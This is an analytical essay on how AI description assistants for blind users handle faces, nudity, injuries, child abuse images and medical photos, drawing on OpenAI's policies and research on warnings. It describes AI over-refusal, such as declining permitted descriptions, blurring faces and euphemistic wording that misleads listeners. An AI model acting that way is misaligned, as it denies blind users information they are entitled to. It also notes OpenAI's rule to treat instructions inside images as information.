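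Practice varied in a small test from July 2025. The developer minimaxir (2025) gave six models a photograph of Barack Obama and asked them to name every notable person in it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and three others named him. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 declined, while Claude Sonnet 4 described somebody speaking in what looked like a library or bookshop. When given a picture of minimaxir, who isn't famous, Claude mentioned a young man in a grey jacket. Newer models have appeared since. The test asked only for names, so GPT-4.1's refusal doesn't show that it would have refused to describe a face.

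No written rule prevents most of these assistants from telling a blind user that a stranger is smiling. The blurring that De Angeli found on Microsoft's cloud service in 2025 was an exception.

### Whom a blurred face protects

Assistants have reason to refuse to name people in a photograph even though the user already has the picture, because a name is new information that lets someone find, contact or shame a stranger. This matters most with sensitive pictures, since a description of a naked or injured body does far more harm with a name attached. An assistant that reliably refuses to name people can therefore describe such pictures more frankly. The protection is incomplete, because a caption, name badge or unusual tattoo may still identify someone.

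Another danger is that an assistant names the wrong person. In minimaxir's test, Mistral Small 3.2 misidentified Priscilla Chan, pictured with her husband, Mark Zuckerberg, as Sheryl Sandberg, a former Meta executive. The mistake was harmless in a picture of a couple walking through Prague, but misnaming a corpse or a naked person could seriously harm someone who isn't in the picture.

These reasons are weaker for public figures in ordinary settings. Refusing to name Obama at a public event protects nobody, and most sighted newspaper readers would have recognised him. Google lets well-known people opt out of recognition, and OpenAI was considering something similar in 2023. Unlike a blanket refusal, an opt-out lets the person in the picture decide.

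Masking a face to prevent anyone from describing it is much harder to defend. The user still has the original photograph and can show it to a friend, a sighted volunteer or another app. Sighted people who receive the same file can see the expression, so the mask hides it only from the blind user, and it is hard to see how that benefits the stranger in the picture.

Masking may still protect the stranger from companies, depending on where it happens. On Azure, Microsoft receives the stranger's face before blurring it. Blurring on the user's phone would protect her better, and some blind photographers would choose to do it themselves. Limits on storing photographs would also help, and the user would still get a description. Be My Eyes has promised not to share photographs with third parties for training, except in tests that users sign up for separately. It also announced that by January 2025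 its policies would include a time frame for automatic deletion.

Two products from 2023 show that hiding people in images can do little to protect their privacy. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition*, Microsoft's Bing Chat blurred faces "for privacy reasons" but then suggested ways to find the person through Google Images or social media. Users lost the description but still got help identifying the person, which was the greater threat. Google's chatbot Bard deleted any uploaded picture of a person, while Google's visual search tool, Lens, correctly identified Altman.

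The worry about unfair or mistaken remarks is better founded. Redmond reports that the app called someone's hair messy, and a stranger might reasonably resent software describing her that way. But apps would avoid most such remarks, without hiding the face, if they followed the audio describers' rule of stating what is visible rather than what they conclude from it.

Redmond compares the dispute to one between a blind passenger with a guide dog and a taxi driver who doesn't want an animal in the car. The passenger's right to bring the dog outweighs the driver's objection. Redmond doubts that society or the law has decided whether a blind person's right to a description similarly outweighs the objections of people who don't want software to analyse their faces. The comparison seems to favour description, because the driver has to put up with a dog, whereas a stranger in a picture only loses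 the chance to hide her expression from one more person. It is less helpful if she objects to a company processing her face at all, because her dispute is then mainly with the company, over what it stores and what else it does with the picture.

### Nudity and injury, where consent is invisible

Biometric law offers little guidance on describing a bare chest or a wound, because neither is a faceprint. Even so, one AppleVis user tried to end an argument about adult images in September 2023 by writing that "the privacy laws are the privacy laws". The case for protecting the person in the picture rests mainly on consent, which an assistant usually can't determine. A woman's nude photograph looks the same whether she sent it to the user or someone stole it from her phone. An injured man may have wanted everyone to see what had happened to him, or he may have asked the photographer to stop.

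OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, mostly resolves this uncertainty in the user's favour. The models should not produce erotica or extreme gore outside contexts such as news, science and art. But they may transform or analyse such material when the user supplies it, and should assume that the user has the right to supply it. OpenAI reasons that transforming content someone already has adds very little risk. It relies largely on other safeguards, such as monitoring and reports from the public, to deal with misuse, because the model often lacks the context to judge. The examples concern text and documents, so applying the rule to photographs takes some interpretation, though "analyse" would naturally include describing them. Sexual content involving minors stays forbidden even when the user supplies it.

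OpenAI's reasoning about access doesn't fully work for a blind user. A blind person who has a naked photograph of a woman doesn't know what she looks like naked until somebody describes it, and the description gives them something close to seeing her. Supporters of equal access can't easily deny this, because their complaint is that blind people lack this information without a description. They can reply that a description exposes her no more than a sighted person's glance would. That reply works for a photograph of a smiling stranger, because a glance doesn't harm her, but it doesn't work for a stolen intimate picture.

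The argument for protection therefore succeeds for intimate pictures that somebody took or shared without consent. But the assistant can't reliably identify them. If it refused to describe any nude photograph, it would also refuse people asking about their own bodies or about a picture that a partner had willingly sent them. It would fail some victims too, because a blind woman who learns that an intimate picture of her is circulating needs to know what it shows before she can decide what to do.

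The user's message is often better evidence of their purpose than the picture. OpenAI instructs its models to refuse people who reveal an illicit purpose, even when the models would give someone else the same information. It also forbids them to question users about their intentions in order to decide whether to help. A man reveals such a purpose if he wants a caption for posting his former girlfriend's nude photograph or asks which of her tattoos other people would recognise, but someone who asks what has just arrived in a message does not. OpenAI also intends to draw a "hard line" against revenge porn and sexual deepfakes (fabricated sexual images of real people) while it explores allowing erotica for adults. Models that judge users by what they write will miss an abuser who keeps his purpose to himself, which is a real drawback of trusting users.

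The case for withholding descriptions of injuries is generally weaker. If a wounded man objects to a newspaper photograph of himself, his complaint is mainly against the photographer and the editor, and describing his injury to a blind reader adds very little to the exposure. Private pictures are harder to judge, because a bystander's photograph of a crash victim may pass from phone to phone and reach people the family would never have wanted to see it.

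But the person asking may be a relative or someone caring for the injured person. One tester in the Be My AI pilot called it "incredible" to get descriptions of family members, including some who had died. It seems unlikely that most of those relatives would have wanted the app to leave them out. If a blind father photographs his daughter's knee to find out whether a cut is still bleeding, an assistant that protects her privacy by refusing to describe the wound could leave her worse off.

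Even when protecting the person in the picture justifies leaving out a detail, the assistant should tell the user that it has left something out. When a law requires OpenAI's models to omit something that the company's own rules would allow, the models must tell the user what type of information is missing and why. Mosen at least heard that the app had obscured the faces for privacy reasons, whereas De Angeli had to ask. An assistant could say that a picture is an intimate photograph of an adult and that the description leaves out the details of her body. This would expose her far less than a full description, and a blind recipient would still know enough to delete the picture, report it or warn her.

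## The case for one content policy for every user

A company may also withhold a description for reasons that have little to do with the person in the picture. It offers the same model to everyone and knows very little about who is asking. Some images are illegal. A vivid description of a sexual or violent photograph is itself sexual or violent text, which the company may not want its product to write. A confident mistake about a rash or a test result can harm the person who relies on it. A company with these concerns may well prefer a single content policy for all its users, blind or sighted.

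OpenAI's policy matters most to users of Be My AI, because OpenAI's model writes their descriptions. The company sets out its policy in the Model Spec, which covers how its models should behave, and in its usage policies, which cover what people may do with them.

### A model that can't see who is asking

Suppose somebody sends an assistant a photograph of a naked woman with the words "Describe this in detail". The assistant receives the same image and words whether the sender is a blind woman checking a picture of herself, a curious fourteen-year-old, or a man who found the picture on his flatmate's phone.

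OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives this lack of context as a reason for written rules. A model has only the conversation to go on, which rarely shows the user's situation or intentions, what the user will do with the answer, or what safeguards exist elsewhere. With specific rules, the model has fewer judgements to make and its behaviour is easier to predict. Publishing the rules helps outsiders tell an intended refusal from a fault and lets them argue about where the limit should be.

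That is a good reason to have rules, but a weaker reason to ignore blindness. Be My Eyes built its app for blind people, so it can tell the model that the user is probably blind. OpenAI lets developers and users change defaults, such as tone and length, but not hard rules. Be My Eyes could therefore ask for longer descriptions of people's bodies, but it could not turn off the rule against erotica and gore, which is a hard rule.

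OpenAI itself could probably override its rule on erotica and gore, which is only a "system" rule. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* explain that since September 2025 the company has ranked system rules below "root" rules, which nothing can override in any conversation.

The policy is also not entirely uniform. OpenAI applies extra rules to teenagers. *Usage policies* (2026), revised in October and effective from 20 November, allows OpenAI to grant particular partners exceptions to some restrictions, depending on the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards. OpenAI gives national security and law enforcement work as an example. The usage policies don't mention blind people or accessibility, but they show OpenAI is willing to vary its rules when it thinks a customer's purpose warrants it.

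A better defence of a single policy is that anyone using a general chatbot can claim to be blind, and the company can't check. Yet a sighted person who lied to get a photograph described would mostly learn what they could already see. They would gain something only if they wanted the writing itself, such as an erotic passage based on the picture. False claims of blindness are therefore a reason to be careful with explicit prose, but hardly a reason to avoid saying that a man in a newspaper photo has a cut on his chest.

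### What OpenAI lets its models describe

OpenAI's Model Spec divides disallowed content into three groups. Sexual content involving minors is "prohibited", dangerous instructions and sensitive personal data are "restricted", and erotica and gore are "sensitive". The exception for transforming or analysing content that users supply covers restricted and sensitive content, but not prohibited content.

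This exception is the closest thing in the policy to a distinction between describing and generating. The model may draw only on the user's own material and must not invent or infer missing parts. The user must include the material directly, and a title or web address isn't enough. OpenAI also restricts the exception to "limited requests" without explaining how limited they must be.

A blind user meets the condition about supplying the material by attaching an explicit photograph, but not by pasting a link to it. The description "A naked man lies on a bed with one hand on his thigh" uses only what is in the picture. An account of what he did next, or a guess at what lies outside the frame, would be new erotica. The condition is close to the audio describers' rule of stating what is visible.

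It is less clear whether describing a photograph counts as transforming it, because the examples concern text. Of the tasks OpenAI lists, classifying is the closest to what a blind user wants. An assistant that answers "This is an explicit photograph of two adults" has classified the picture, and OpenAI names content moderation and annotation as legitimate uses of the exception. So the policy fairly firmly supports telling users what kind of picture they have. Support for a detailed description has to come from the broader word "analyze".

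OpenAI could reply that its ban on erotica covers text and sound as well as images, and that a sufficiently explicit description is erotica regardless of where the facts came from. But the exception applies even to output that the rules would otherwise disallow, so if describing an image counts as analysis, an explicit description still falls under the exception. OpenAI has published no example that settles the question.

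One of OpenAI's reasons for the exception applies poorly to photographs. The company argues that translating or spell-checking disallowed text adds little risk, partly because many simpler tools can do the same, but few simpler tools can tell a blind person what a photograph shows.

The table sets out how the Model Spec applies to four kinds of picture.

| Picture | Writing about the subject from scratch | Working on material the user supplies | What OpenAI leaves open |
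|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised minor | Forbidden, apart from non-graphic factual or educational discussion | Also forbidden | Whether the model may tell an unsuspecting recipient what the picture is |
| Explicit picture of adults | Forbidden outside contexts such as science and art | Allowed for limited requests | Whether a detailed description counts |
| Serious injury or death | Extreme gore forbidden outside contexts such as news and history | Allowed for limited requests | Where "extreme" begins |
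| Rash, wound or home test | Allowed, with a disclaimer where bad advice could cause immediate injury | Allowed | Where describing ends and medical advice begins |

These rules do not require an assistant to leave out the wound when describing the newspaper photograph, because the injury is probably not extreme gore, the context is news, and the user supplied the picture. An assistant that refuses to describe it is over-refusing, meaning that it declines a request its provider's policy permits.

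That can easily happen. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not fully follow the Model Spec, which describes behaviour the company wants now or within about three months. Training can also teach a model unintended habits. The Spec covers only the model, and the product's monitoring and enforcement may block a picture separately. The rules above come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI summarised two later updates, in December 2025 and August 2026, without mentioning any change to these rules.

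OpenAI's usage policies forbid using its services for sexual violence or "non-consensual intimate content", but they don't mention describing pictures.

### The missing adult setting

A setting for verified adults would remove one of the provider's main uncertainties, and OpenAI has discussed one for some time. The Model Spec records that many users and developers supported a "grown-up mode" after its first release in May 2024. Wilkins reports in *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut* that the company at first prohibited all sexual content, then relaxed that position, and about eight months later said it would loosen its rules further. In October 2025, Sam Altman posted about allowing erotica for adults.

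Users expected the change that December. One complained on OpenAI's forum, in *The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, that ChatGPT had told him it would never allow explicit content. A chatbot is a poor source on its maker's plans, so his complaint is better evidence of confusion than of OpenAI's policy.

OpenAI has since added detail to its written rules mainly for young users. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17 on 18 December. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026) reports that the following March the company gave developers ready-made policies to build into apps for teenagers, covering graphic sexual and violent content among other subjects. The November 2026 usage policies prohibit exposing minors to such content. They do not mention an adult setting, and neither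 do OpenAI's notes on model releases up to August 2026.

Those documents don't rule out a setting that OpenAI announced elsewhere, but they contain no promise of fuller descriptions for adults who prove their age. The planned mode also may not have helped blind users much, because OpenAI wrote about letting people *generate* erotica and gore. The exception for supplied material may already allow an assistant to describe an explicit photograph that a blind adult gives it.

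Nor would proof of the user's age settle whether the person in the photograph had consented.

### Sexualised images of minors

Illegality is the best reason to refuse a description, though it applies to few pictures. Under its usage policies, OpenAI bans child sexual abuse material, including anything partly or wholly AI-generated, and reports apparent cases to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports. US law requires online services to report apparent abuse material once they know of it. It is hard to think how a blind user's interests could justify describing such an image in detail.

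Telling the user what the file is would reveal much less than describing it. OpenAI's Model Spec lets models discuss sexual content involving minors in factual, non-graphic terms for education, and refer to abuse in non-graphic terms when someone recounts a personal experience. "This appears to be a sexual image of a child, so I can't describe it" is at least as restrained as either. OpenAI gives no example of a user who unknowingly received such a picture, so it remains unsettled whether its models should answer this way.

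A bare refusal would be dangerous here, because a blind user who hears only "I can't help with this image" might keep the file, or spread it further by forwarding it to a friend to find out what it shows.

Blind recipients also take a risk that sighted ones don't, because they have to upload the picture to a company before an assistant can tell them what it is. OpenAI states no exception for people who upload an image for this reason. It lets users appeal against enforcement mistakes, but an innocent recipient could lose access to the service and be reported before anyone considers why they uploaded the picture.

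Both documents forbid sexual content and sexualisation, but not child nudity as such. A blind father who photographs his baby's nappy rash is not asking for sexual content, so he has not broken the rule. If a cautious filter blocked the photograph anyway, he would lose information about his child's health.

The law usually gives a provider much less reason to refuse to describe images of adults. When a nude or a news photograph of the dead is legal to possess, a company that declines to describe it is applying its own standards. It may be entitled to those standards, but it can't cite child abuse law to defend them.

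### When the user already has the picture

Providers also worry that people will use descriptions to do harm. OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4V describes a risk specific to pictures, in which a photograph and a question may each be harmless alone but harmful together. To train against this, OpenAI took written requests for harmful advice and replaced the most dangerous words with pictures, so that a photograph of a knife could stand for the word "kill". In OpenAI's internal tests after training, the model refused 97.2 percent of requests for illicit advice.

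In that example the danger comes from the advice, and the photograph only hides what the user wants. Telling a blind user that a picture shows a knife doesn't help them hurt anyone, so a provider can describe the knife and still refuse to give the advice.

Text inside pictures is a harder case. OpenAI also ran uploaded images through software that reads printed words and scored the text for harmful content, to stop people from evading its text filters by photographing a forbidden request. But blind people often use assistants to read print, and someone who photographs an anonymous letter to find out what it says may be submitting the kind of threats that score as harmful. The Model Spec has a more precise safeguard. It tells models to treat instructions inside images as information and not to obey them, which would let an assistant read out a threatening letter without acting on anything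 in it.

The same system card describes a check for explicit uploads modelled on the one OpenAI had built for DALL·E, its image generator. Someone could use a generator to turn an uploaded nude into a new picture, including a sexual fake of a real person. An assistant describing an image produces only words, so a filter suited to the generator may be needlessly strict for it.

Elsewhere, OpenAI tolerates much more risk with material that users supply. In one Model Spec example, a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a file of names, class years and phone numbers. OpenAI counts a refusal as a violation, even though the file would make it easier to pester everyone in the directory. It would be inconsistent to allow that but refuse, for fear of misuse, to mention the blood in a newspaper photograph.

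The worry is stronger when the user may be a child. A sighted fourteen-year-old who uploads an explicit picture has already seen it, so a description exposes him to little new. A blind fourteen-year-old would learn almost all of its content from the assistant. This difference supports equal access for adults, but it also gives a provider that can't tell users' ages a reason to leave out explicit detail by default. It doesn't justify concealing the kind of picture, since a child who has been sent a nude photograph needs to know that in order to tell someone.

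### Rashes, scans and tests

OpenAI based its warning about medical images on tests by medically trained people, whom it asked to look for weaknesses in GPT-4V before release. They found that the model sometimes answered a question about a medical image correctly and sometimes got the same question wrong. It also made mistakes about left and right. Doctors view a scan as though the patient were facing them, so the right side of the image is the patient's left. A model that misses this may place a disease on the wrong side of the body. OpenAI concluded that this version was not fit for "any medical function" and should not replace professional advice, diagnosis or treatment.

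People asked for such help anyway. When the company sampled requests from early users of the model, it found questions about diagnosis, treatment and taking medication. Blind testers of Be My AI also reported that the model could make basic errors in a matter-of-fact tone. One said it had "very confidently" told them about a menu item that wasn't there.

These findings are now old. OpenAI finished training GPT-4V in 2022, and by July 2026 it was calling GPT-5.6 Sol its flagship model in ChatGPT. Its release notes from May 2025 to August 2026 list many new models but no accuracy figures for rashes, scans or home tests. The 2023 results therefore can't establish how often a current model is wrong, but the general improvement in models since then doesn't prove that they are safe for this purpose. A convincing test would have to use blind people's own photographs, because clear pictures from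 a medical textbook don't have the framing problems that Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues recorded when blind users photographed ordinary objects.

OpenAI's written policy has stayed cautious about medical questions without forbidding them. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a summary of the October 2025 revision by the law firm Baker Donelson, explains that OpenAI's tools are no substitute for professional medical advice but that users can still ask them medical questions. The November 2026 version, aimed more at developers, prohibits building tools that give others tailored advice requiring a licence unless a licensed professional is suitably involved. It also forbids any suggestion that the AI holds professional credentials.

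An app for blind users therefore has some reason to avoid diagnosis. "This is ringworm, so use an antifungal cream" looks much more like tailored medical advice than a description such as "A raised red ring about the size of a coin, with paler skin in the middle." OpenAI doesn't make this distinction itself, but it is difficult to read its policy as forbidding the description.

In an example from OpenAI's Model Spec, a user shows the model a picture of themselves chopping vegetables with a loose grip on the knife and asks if they are doing it correctly. In the approved answer, the model says that it isn't an expert, that the grip looks a little loose and that the user could watch a video on handling knives. OpenAI rejects an answer that only recommends professional guidance, because it "refuses to be helpful". By the same reasoning, when a blind user asks whether a cut looks infected, the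 assistant should describe any redness and swelling and warn that a photograph can't settle the question, rather than only advising them to see a doctor.

Such a warning helps only if it varies with the picture, because a listener who hears the same disclaimer with every medical photograph can't tell a clear result from a guess. With a pregnancy test, the assistant could say that one line is distinct, that it can't tell whether there is a faint second one, and that a photograph in better light might help. The user could then take another picture, repeat the test or ask somebody they trust.

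The argument for refusing part of a request is stronger when a mistake could injure someone before they had a chance to check. An assistant that can't read the whole label on a pill bottle should not guess the dose, but it can still read out the words it is sure of and say which part is illegible.

Scans differ again because most sighted people can't interpret them either, so a blind patient who gets no diagnosis from an assistant isn't missing something that others learn by looking. Equal access supports a plain description of the image, but the wording needs care. "There is a pale patch on the left" may leave a patient worried about the wrong lung. "There is a pale patch on the left side of the picture, which is normally the patient's right" gives the same visual information and is much less likely to mislead.

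## The case for softening: sparing the listener distress

An assistant might also hold back to spare the listener distress. On this view, nobody should have to hear about gore, death or a stranger's genitals without warning, so an assistant describing images to blind people should use gentle words or leave out the worst details.

The worry about distress is more serious when descriptions are spoken. Instagram covers some pictures with a blur and a warning, and a sighted person who uncovers one can still look away. A blind listener can silence her screen reader at any moment, but she hears the description word by word and may hear something distressing before she knows to stop it. People nearby, such as other bus passengers, can also hear an explicit description if her phone reads it through its speaker, whereas a sighted passenger could tilt the screen away from them.

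In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, the philosopher Joel Feinberg set conditions for when the law may ban offensive material. One was that people could not avoid it without unreasonable effort. Obscene remarks over a loudspeaker meet that condition, but a book does not, because people can leave it closed. A spoken description without a warning is closer to the loudspeaker. A listener who asks "What's in this picture?" is not requesting gore if she has no idea that the picture contains any.

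An assistant could respond to this worry by refusing, using a euphemism, giving a warning, or describing the picture generally and adding details only on request. These responses differ in how much they let the listener decide.

### Hard and soft paternalism

Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Paternalism*, counts an act as paternalistic if it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, the person has not consented to it, and whoever does it acts only because they believe it will benefit that person.

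The last condition excludes many refusals. If an assistant won't describe a nude because its provider doesn't want to publish erotica, the refusal may be wrong, but it isn't paternalistic. Whether a vague description meets the first condition depends on the dispute about equal access, because Dworkin's clear cases of interference include withholding information "that the person has a right to have". Supporters of equal access think blind adults have that right, but someone who disagrees could say that a vague description isn't interference.

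Philosophers usually explain the main division within paternalism, between soft and hard, with an example from John Stuart Mill. A man is about to cross an unsafe bridge, and there is no time to warn him. Mill argued that an officer may seize him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the man knows about the danger and still wants to cross, a soft paternalist lets him go, because soft paternalism allows interference only to make sure that a person's choice is informed and voluntary. A hard paternalist may override an informed adult's choice for that adult's own good, and so may stop him anyway.

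Feinberg accepted only soft paternalism. He imagined a patient asking a doctor for a harmful drug. In Feinberg's view, if the patient wrongly believes the drug is harmless, the state may back the doctor's refusal because the patient would be acting in ignorance. But Feinberg thought the state could hardly overrule a patient who knows about the harm and thinks the pleasure is worth it, unless the risk is so extreme that it casts doubt on whether he is choosing freely. A blind man who would rather be upset than not know what happened to his brother is making the same kind of choice, at much lower risk. Feinberg was writing about legal coercion, which no AI company can use, but Dworkin notes that some writers also apply the concept of paternalism to institutions and individuals.

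A warning is hardly paternalism by these definitions. Dworkin points out that a label on a cigarette packet doesn't interfere with any smoker's liberty, and "This picture shows a serious injury" leaves the listener just as free. A two-step description interferes slightly more, because the assistant names the kind of picture and then waits. The pause resembles stopping the man at the bridge, and it is soft paternalism as long as a single request gets the details. Asking three times whether the user is sure goes beyond checking the choice and becomes resistance to it.

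Refusing to describe a picture for the listener's own good is hard paternalism if he knows what kind of picture it is and still wants to hear about it. If he doesn't know, saying "I can't help with this image" isn't soft paternalism, because it leaves him as uninformed as before.

A euphemism is probably the worst of these responses, though it sounds the mildest. Dworkin mentions a doctor who tells a woman that her husband died instantly, when he drowned horribly. He also observes that people can deceive without lying, by saying something true that leads the hearer to infer something false. Describing a man bleeding from the chest as having "had a hard day" deceives in this way. Unlike a refusal, a euphemism gives the user no reason to try another app or ask a friend. Dworkin accepts that a good enough reason might outweigh the wrong of a kind lie. But the doctor has at least met the widow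 and can judge what she could bear, whereas an assistant usually has almost no information about its listener.

Philosophers disagree about where soft paternalism ends, and *Hard and Soft Paternalism* (2018) critically assesses Feinberg's account and considers several alternatives. The word "informed" is also difficult to apply to image description, because a blind user knows everything relevant about a picture only after somebody has described it. A warning therefore has to reveal some of the content so that the user can decide about the rest.

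### The dignity of risk

Writers on disability have had their own reasons to distrust protection. *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded* (Perske, 1972) describes a visit to Denmark and Sweden to see how those countries treated people with intellectual disabilities. (The disability scholar Garland-Thomson (2022) writes in *What Du Bois and I Know About Dignity of Risk* that a bioethicist now winces at such language.) In one Swedish workshop, deaf workers with intellectual disabilities operated heavy lathes. They couldn't hear when a machine was about to break, so the foreman taught them to watch for it.

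Perske argued that denying people ordinary risks harms their dignity and development and makes others think less of them. He wrote that there can be "a dehumanizing indignity in safety". When a small group of disabled people moved into a two-storey house, some local governments demanded an outside fire escape, special exits and an expensive fire detection system. They required none of this if a professional moved a family of the same size into the same house. An assistant imposes a similar special rule when it tells blind readers less about a battlefield photograph than the newspaper shows everyone else.

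The comparison has limits. Perske wanted disabled people to have a "fair and prudent share" of risk, suited to what each could do, and he did not want to abolish protection. He also based much of his case on the idea that people learn by facing risks. For example, members of youth clubs in Stockholm had to find their own way home from unfamiliar parts of the city, which taught them to ask directions and catch the right bus. People probably don't learn anything comparable from hearing a description of a corpse.

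His point about dignity applies better to blind users. If shielding people with intellectual disabilities from ordinary risks is demeaning, shielding blind adults is even harder to justify, because blindness doesn't affect their judgement. The Institute on Community Integration's *40 Big Ideas* still treats the right to be in situations that involve risk as a foundation of self-determination, the movement for disabled people to direct their own lives.

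### What experiments on warnings have found

If warnings spared people distress, that would be a strong reason to add them to descriptions. *Typology of content warnings and trigger warnings*, a systematic review, defines such warnings as statements at the start of a text or video that alert people to potentially distressing material. According to The Mental Elf, a website that summarises mental health research, supporters say warnings let people choose what to engage with, while critics fear they make people over-sensitive.

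Bridgland, Jones and Bellet (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings, Content Warnings, and Content Notes*, searched 407 records and combined the 12 studies that met their criteria. They compared people who received a warning with people who did not, and expressed each difference as an effect size:

d = (average of the warned group − average of the unwarned group) / standard deviation

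Warnings raised anxiety before the material appeared by 0.43 standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with a warning was more anxious beforehand than about two thirds of the people without one. The effects on distress afterwards (0.02) and on avoidance (0.06) were close to zero. The Association for Psychological Science's *Caution*, which summarises the version published in 2023, reports that the finding on distress comes from nine studies and the findings on anxiety and avoidance from five each. Most of the 12 studies included some trauma survivors.

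*Trigger Warnings Are Trivially Helpful* (2019) also found similar distress, intrusive thoughts and avoidance with and without warnings, including among people with a history of trauma. The British Psychological Society's *Do trigger warnings work as intended?* adds that the anxiety people felt beforehand showed in their heart rates, and that in one study people were more likely to pick an article if it carried a warning.

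Instagram's blurred screens are a closer comparison for an assistant describing a picture. Takarangi, Bridgland and Simister (2023), in *A nervous wait*, ran three studies of them. In one, participants spent five minutes viewing positive and neutral images, along with screens they could uncover to see negative ones. The researchers concluded that the screens made people anxious beforehand and did not lessen their reaction to the pictures. Earlier research had found that about 85 percent of people uncovered a single blurred image. Simister, Bridgland and Takarangi (2024), in *To look or not to look*, extended this to a series of images and found that the screens did not deter vulnerable people either.

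People don't predict well how warnings will affect them. In *Students' Beliefs About Trigger Warnings*, 48 percent of students thought a warning would make them avoid the material, and 60 percent thought it would increase their dread. Experiments support the prediction about dread much better than the one about avoidance.

Curiosity may explain part of the gap. Bridgland told The Independent that warnings are often short and vague, sometimes just "TW", and that people look to find out what they are missing. *Beyond the blur*, a thesis on Instagram's screens, likewise found that wanting information was one of the main reasons people uncovered a picture. A warning that names the content leaves less to wonder about, and it doesn't appear to increase distress, since people who read a brief description of a blurred picture before uncovering it end up about as distressed as people who don't.

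None of this work is direct evidence of how blind listeners respond. The Association for Psychological Science describes participants who read and viewed the material and mentions no blind people, and the experiments with blurred screens depended on participants seeing the blur. They also measured distress, and a warning can be useful without reducing it. Someone who hears "This is an explicit photograph" on a bus can choose to put in an earphone or wait until she gets home, even if the rest of the description then upsets her just as much.

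The results do weaken the assumption that adults would generally rather not know. Feinberg allowed officials to presume that a choice isn't fully voluntary if most calm, informed people would never make it. Most people shown a blurred picture choose to look, so an assistant can't presume on that basis that a blind adult who asks for the details doesn't really want them. The 15 percent or so who left the picture covered are a reason to give a warning, but not to withhold the description from everyone else.

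### When an AI mirror gives its opinion

Sometimes the assistant's judgment of a picture causes the distress. Blind people have long relied on sighted people "to act as their mirrors" (Pradhan and Daniels 2021, quoted in Lu 2024). AI assistants now do this too, and TechRepublic's *How AI Mirrors Are Changing the Way Blind People See Themselves* (2026) presents them as giving visual feedback that was previously impossible.

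*Pitfalls in Assistive Models for the Blind* summarises a BBC article by the blind journalist Milagros Costabel, who used Be My Eyes while applying skin-care products. The app told her that her skin "definitely doesn't look like the almost perfect example of reflective skin". It also suggested that her face might look more like what her culture considers beautiful if her jaw were less elongated. She reported that many blind people she interviewed found such tools both empowering and disorienting. Psychologists worry that these assessments could contribute to anxiety and depression.

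Most of what hurt Costabel was the comparison of her face with a cultural ideal, so her experience doesn't show that blind people need softer descriptions. The assistant added that comparison itself, since a photograph can show a long jaw but not how it compares with an ideal. The norms of audio description already rule out such comparisons. If Costabel had a rash on her cheek, however, she would need to hear about it, even if the news was unwelcome. An assistant could avoid the insult by not ranking faces and still report rashes.

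Users sometimes want judgement. The chief executive of Envision, which makes a similar app, said he was surprised by how many customers used it for make-up and outfits, and that their first question was often how they looked. Someone who asks whether a shirt has a stain hasn't asked for an opinion, but someone who asks whether it suits him has, and evasive praise would be useless to him.

Costabel also interviewed a 20-year-old man who had used an AI model to choose photographs for a dating profile. Its descriptions didn't match his own understanding of his hair colour and expressions, and he said such mismatches could make a person feel insecure. Gentler wording would not have helped, because his trouble was not knowing whether to believe the description. These are a few people's experiences, reported second-hand, so they can't show how common such distress is.

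### Three ways to describe one wound

A description can be gently worded without leaving out detail, though defenders of softening often treat the two as though one required the other. Here are three invented descriptions of the newspaper photograph of the wounded man that illustrate the difference.

| Wording | Description | What the listener learns about the injury |
|---|---|---|
| Euphemistic | "A man rests on a kerb. It has clearly been a very hard day for him." | Nothing |
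| Plain | "A man without a shirt sits on a kerb outside a damaged building, looking into the camera with his mouth open. He has a deep cut across his chest, and blood has run down to his belt." | Where the wound is, that it is deep, and how far the blood has run |
| Lurid | "A screaming man slumps on a kerb, his chest hacked open in a savage attack, blood gushing everywhere." | That his chest is badly wounded, along with several claims that the photograph doesn't support |

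The lurid version is both more upsetting and less accurate than the plain one. A still photograph can't show that a man is screaming, and an open mouth may only mean he is out of breath. Flying glass from the damaged building could have cut him, so "savage attack" is a guess. "Gushing everywhere" omits where the blood stops and falsely implies that it doesn't. An assistant can drop all of these words without withholding anything visible.

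Tone is how a description presents its facts, and information is what the listener could report afterwards. With the plain description, she could tell somebody where the man is hurt and how far the blood has run, but she couldn't even say that he is injured if she had heard only the euphemism.

One objection is that no wording is neutral. Dworkin cites a well-known finding that people are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90 percent of patients survive it than if they hear that 10 percent die. Describers can't avoid influencing listeners through their wording, but that gives them no reason to prefer vagueness. If two descriptions contain the same facts, an assistant may reasonably pick the calmer one.

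A calmer word can still hide more from a blind listener than from a sighted one. *Does Trauma-Informed Care Have a Place in Audiology?* suggests that clinicians testing a child's hearing say "tip" instead of "probe" to avoid alarming the parents. A sighted parent can see the object, so the gentler word conceals very little. A blind listener who is told that the man has a "mark" on his chest has only that word to rely on, and will probably imagine something much less serious than a deep cut.

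An accurate description of a photograph of a dead child will distress many people, however plainly and calmly an assistant words it, just as the photograph distresses sighted people. None of the experiments on warnings compared plain descriptions with lurid ones, so the belief that plain words upset people less is common sense rather than a finding.

Concern about distress therefore justifies a calm tone and a warning before details the listener could not have expected. It doesn't justify giving an adult who wants the details less than a full account. For the newspaper photograph, the warning could be one sentence: "This is a news photograph of an injured man, with blood visible." The listener can then ask for the plain description, put in an earphone first, or move on.

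Warnings aren't always worthwhile, since they seem to make people anxious without making the material easier to bear. A blind father who asks whether the cut on his daughter's knee is still bleeding already knows there is a wound, and a warning about blood would only delay the answer. If the photograph shows that the cut is much deeper than he thought, the assistant should tell him immediately, because he may need to take her to a doctor.

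## What blind users ask for and what omission costs them

Researchers have good evidence of what blind people want from image descriptions in general, but much weaker evidence of what they want from a description of a wound or a naked body, because studies have mostly asked about ordinary pictures and documents, such as products, family photographs and bank statements. People who defend softening often assume that blind listeners would rather not hear the worst, while supporters of equal access assume that they want whatever a sighted person would get.

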